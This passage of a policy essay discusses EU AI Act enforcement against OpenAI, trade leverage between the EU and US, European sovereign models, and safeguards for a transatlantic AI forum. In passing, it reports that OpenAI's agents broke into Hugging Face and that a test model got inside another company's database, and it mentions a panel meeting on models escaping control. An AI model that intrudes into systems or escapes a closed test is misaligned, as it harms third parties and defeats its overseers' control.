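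The Commission's position would then be strongest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already had clearance to release, and weakest on the prototype, unless staff were already using it for ordinary work. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

Two further points could decide the matter. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission could argue that a model inside another company's database was in the real world. OpenAI could answer that it had set up a closed test and never meant the model to leave. The second is that the break-in happened in July, before the Commission could enforce developers' duties. Those duties began in August 2025, but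 the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes. A case that relied on OpenAI's conduct since August would be safer.

Because so much is open to argument, careless talk in a forum could do damage. If an American official asked the Commission to treat OpenAI leniently and the Commission later closed the case, few people would believe that the research exemption was the reason. If the Commission fined OpenAI after a private briefing from CAISI, the company would argue in court that it never had a chance to answer the evidence.

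### What Turnberry left open

The US can also press the Commission through trade, without mentioning an AI case. Trump and von der Leyen agreed on a trade framework at Turnberry in July 2025, and the two sides published a joint statement that August. The US capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, and the EU promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods.

The statement already linked trade to AI. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to align its technology security rules with American ones, and in return the US would try to make chip exports to Europe easier.

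European institutions completed much of their side of the deal while Fable 5 was offline. Stan's *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (2026) reported on 16 June that the European Parliament had approved it by 440 votes to 151. EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reported on 25 June that the Council of the EU had adopted the two regulations that carry out the tariff promises. The EU apparently did not try to delay the deal until the US restored the models. Bargaining continued, however, and by mid-July the EU was asking the US to exempt €150 billion worth of goods from duties, according to Euronews' *EU pushes US to exempt €150 billion worth of EU goods* (2026).

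The deal did not settle American complaints about European digital rules. The complaints mainly concern the Digital Markets Act, which limits what the largest platforms may do to competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content and other risks. American officials see both laws as a tax on American success, since most of the largest platforms are American. The Commission replies that the laws apply to any company of that size. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), an interview published on the day of the June letter, reports that European regulators were not giving way and blamed Apple for deciding not to roll out Siri AI.

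The US has repeatedly tied these rules to trade and technology exports. In August 2025, days after the joint statement, Trump threatened countries that had such rules with new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. That November, Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that easier terms for their steel and aluminium depended on a more "balanced" approach to digital rules. In December, the US Trade Representative's office threatened European service companies with retaliation and named several, including Mistral, the Paris AI developer. Lutnick later signed the June letter, so the same official handled both subjects.

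The two disputes are also merging on the European side. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so it now supervises OpenAI under two laws.

None of this proves that the US has traded access to a model for a concession on digital rules, but it would be easy to do. An American negotiator could mention that European banks' places on a trusted-partner list were under review, then ask how the OpenAI case was going.

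### Should the EU use its own leverage?

Some Europeans would welcome that conversation, because the EU has things to bargain with. American developers want to sell to its 450 million people, and American chip designers depend on ASML's lithography machines. The EU also has a law against economic coercion, in force since 2023, that allows it to restrict a country's services, investment or access to public contracts. If the EU discussed only model access, it would mostly be asking for favours. If it discussed all these issues together, it could offer Washington something in return. Refusing to link them while Washington does so anyway would seem to give up that bargaining power.

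The argument is persuasive about access but much weaker about enforcement. Article 101 bases fines on the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, not on unrelated matters such as steel tariffs. A European company that builds on a frontier model can lodge a complaint about its developer, and the Commission must then hear the company before closing the case. If the Commission dropped a case to please Washington, every other developer would conclude that the law was negotiable and ask its own government to intervene.

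Chip-making equipment is also a poor source of leverage for Europe. The Dutch government, which issues the export licences, might not want to put ASML, the country's most valuable company, at risk over a dispute about a chatbot. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from San Diego, so the United States could retaliate quickly. A shortage of advanced chips would also hurt the European data centres that are supposed to buy $40 billion of them.

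The Trade and Technology Council's history does not clearly support either side. Its export-control work went well while it avoided sensitive trade disputes, but avoiding them was not enough to keep the council going.

The EU could reasonably bargain over long-term access to models in its trade talks, where everybody expects bargaining and ministers are accountable for the result. It should keep AI Act cases and warnings about dangerous incidents out of any bargain. A government that withholds a warning to win a tariff concession could also endanger its own public, since its hospitals may be using the same model a week later.

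### Building European models instead

Another group of Europeans would rather not put effort into dealing with Washington at all. They argue that a forum can give them only promises, which a US commerce secretary can break without warning. A model that runs on European computers under European control would still be available if that happened.

The Commission has accepted part of this argument. In July Virkkunen said that Europe "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She acknowledged that frontier models are costly to build. When it presented its cybersecurity plan, the European Commission (2026) pointed to resources such as AI factories, which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers, and future gigafactories, which would each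 have about 100,000 advanced chips. It also announced an equity fund for European technology in the Tech Sovereignty Package.

Its supporters are right that this would reduce the damage from another June, but the independence would be incomplete. The gigafactories would probably run on chips designed in the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security controls those too, as its January 2025 rule showed. Chips already installed in Finland are much harder to take away than an online service, so a gigafactory would still be a great improvement on a subscription. Producing a model that a bank would choose over the best American one would also take years.

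Most prominent voices want Europe to build its own AI industry and to develop the technology responsibly. On 13 November European leaders discussed both aims in Dublin with Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who warns about the technology's dangers (Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026)). In September von der Leyen had called for slower development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)). Even *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which puts foreign access first, does not rule out a European frontier project.

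The best argument for doing both is that a European model would not protect anyone from American ones. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face whether or not it was an OpenAI customer. A hospital in Lyon that used only Mistral would need the same warning as one that used ChatGPT. A credible European alternative would also help Europe in the forum, because Washington would gain less from cutting off access if European customers could move elsewhere.

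A forum would take little money from the gigafactories, since two officials in each capital could run its secretariat. Skilled staff are scarcer than money. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. They would be needed for evaluations and investigations as well as for meetings with the Americans.

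### Would it import European regulation?

Washington has a different worry. On 1 September, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. The administration does not appear to have commented on a standing forum with the Europeans, but it would probably object that CAISI would adopt a test the AI Office had helped design, developers would build their models to pass it, and Americans would end up with European rules that Congress had never voted on. Senator Ted Cruz raised a similar concern in November 2024, when he asked the Justice Department to look into foreign influence on American AI policy.

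Virkkunen replied at the same G20 meeting that "the differences are not so big" in practice, because state laws and court cases do in America what advance regulation does in Europe. That may not reassure Kratsios, who dislikes the state laws too. A better answer is that European rules reach American companies without any forum. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice because they sell in Europe, and California and New York wrote their own laws.

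The objection still has some substance, because officials who use the same incident scale for three years will be tempted to write it into law. The founding text could repeat the Trade and Technology Council's promise that each side remains free to regulate as it chooses, and state that the forum's tests and definitions are not proposals for legislation. The Europeans would also have to give up on using the forum to win mandatory testing in the United States. This would disappoint some of the 21 governments that signed the September statement, but they can pursue mandatory testing elsewhere.

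### Rules for separating the roles

Competition authorities have dealt with much the same problem for decades. Under a 1991 agreement, the Commission and the US authorities tell each other about cases that affect the other side's important interests. They can discuss a merger that both are reviewing, usually after the companies agree in writing to let them share confidential documents. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, which the Justice Department had been ready to allow. American politicians were furious, but the officials kept working together and agreed on better procedures the following year.

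An AI forum should be stricter than that at first, because its members would include politicians and export officials as well as regulators. It should not discuss open cases, and its members would have to define "open" carefully. The Commission can use most of its powers before it formally opens proceedings, so a ban that began only then would have let the forum discuss October's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. But if a general questionnaire counted as an open case, the forum could not mention any of the 30 or more providers that received one in September. The ban could begin when an authority first questions one company about a suspected breach.

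| Stage | What the forum could hear | What would stay with the case team |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire to many developers | The subjects of the questions | Each company's answers |
| Questions to one company about an incident | Technical facts that others need to stop the harm | Whether the company broke the law |
| Formal proceedings | Public announcements | Evidence, arguments and possible fines |
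| Order to restrict a model | The model, the date and who will lose access | The reasons, until the company has them |
| Closed case | The public decision and its technical lessons | Trade secrets |

The fourth row is the hardest to apply. Under the notice rule, the US government would hear about a European restriction up to 72 hours before it took effect, and would surely use some of that time to object. The Commission could require objections to be in writing, send them to the case team and show them to the company. It would have to promise the company this access specifically, because the July regulation gives companies no right to see the Commission's own correspondence. Without that promise, OpenAI might never learn what the US government had said for or against it. The same rules should apply to American investigations of European companies.

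Separate staff would make the ban more credible. Anyone investigating a developer should not attend meetings about that developer's models, and anyone who attends those meetings should not join the case later. The AI Office has only 40 safety specialists, too few for two complete teams, but it could send its international staff to most meetings and let investigators attend only sessions on general test methods. Trade negotiators on both sides should not attend any meetings. Separation is impossible at the top, because von der Leyen leads the whole Commission and the commerce secretary handles tariffs, export licences and CAISI. The working meetings therefore need the strictest rules.

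Limits on the use of information would protect what members tell one another. Article 78 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to ask only for data it strictly needs and to delete them when it no longer needs them. The forum could extend the protection proposed for incident notices to everything its members hear there, so that nobody may use it as evidence or pass it to trade officials. If the AI Office learned of a weak filter from CAISI, it would have to ask the developer for the facts under its own powers before it could rely on them. Companies will rightly object that the office would still know what to ask. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not use information from a Commission investigation as evidence but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia". The forum should therefore not promise that officials will forget what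 they hear, because it could not keep that promise.

Finally, the forum could publish a record of topics after every meeting. The Commission's scientific panel on AI does something similar. Its experts sign declarations of confidentiality, but the Commission discloses on its *AI scientific panel* page that they held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and related subjects. The forum could publish the date, the agencies present and the subjects within a week, and withhold a subject for longer only if naming it would reveal an unrepaired flaw or a coming order. The record should also note every attempt to raise an open case or a tariff, and who made it. Trump and von der Leyen could still settle cases and tariffs by telephone, but the record would give their officials a good reason to refuse to do so on their behalf.
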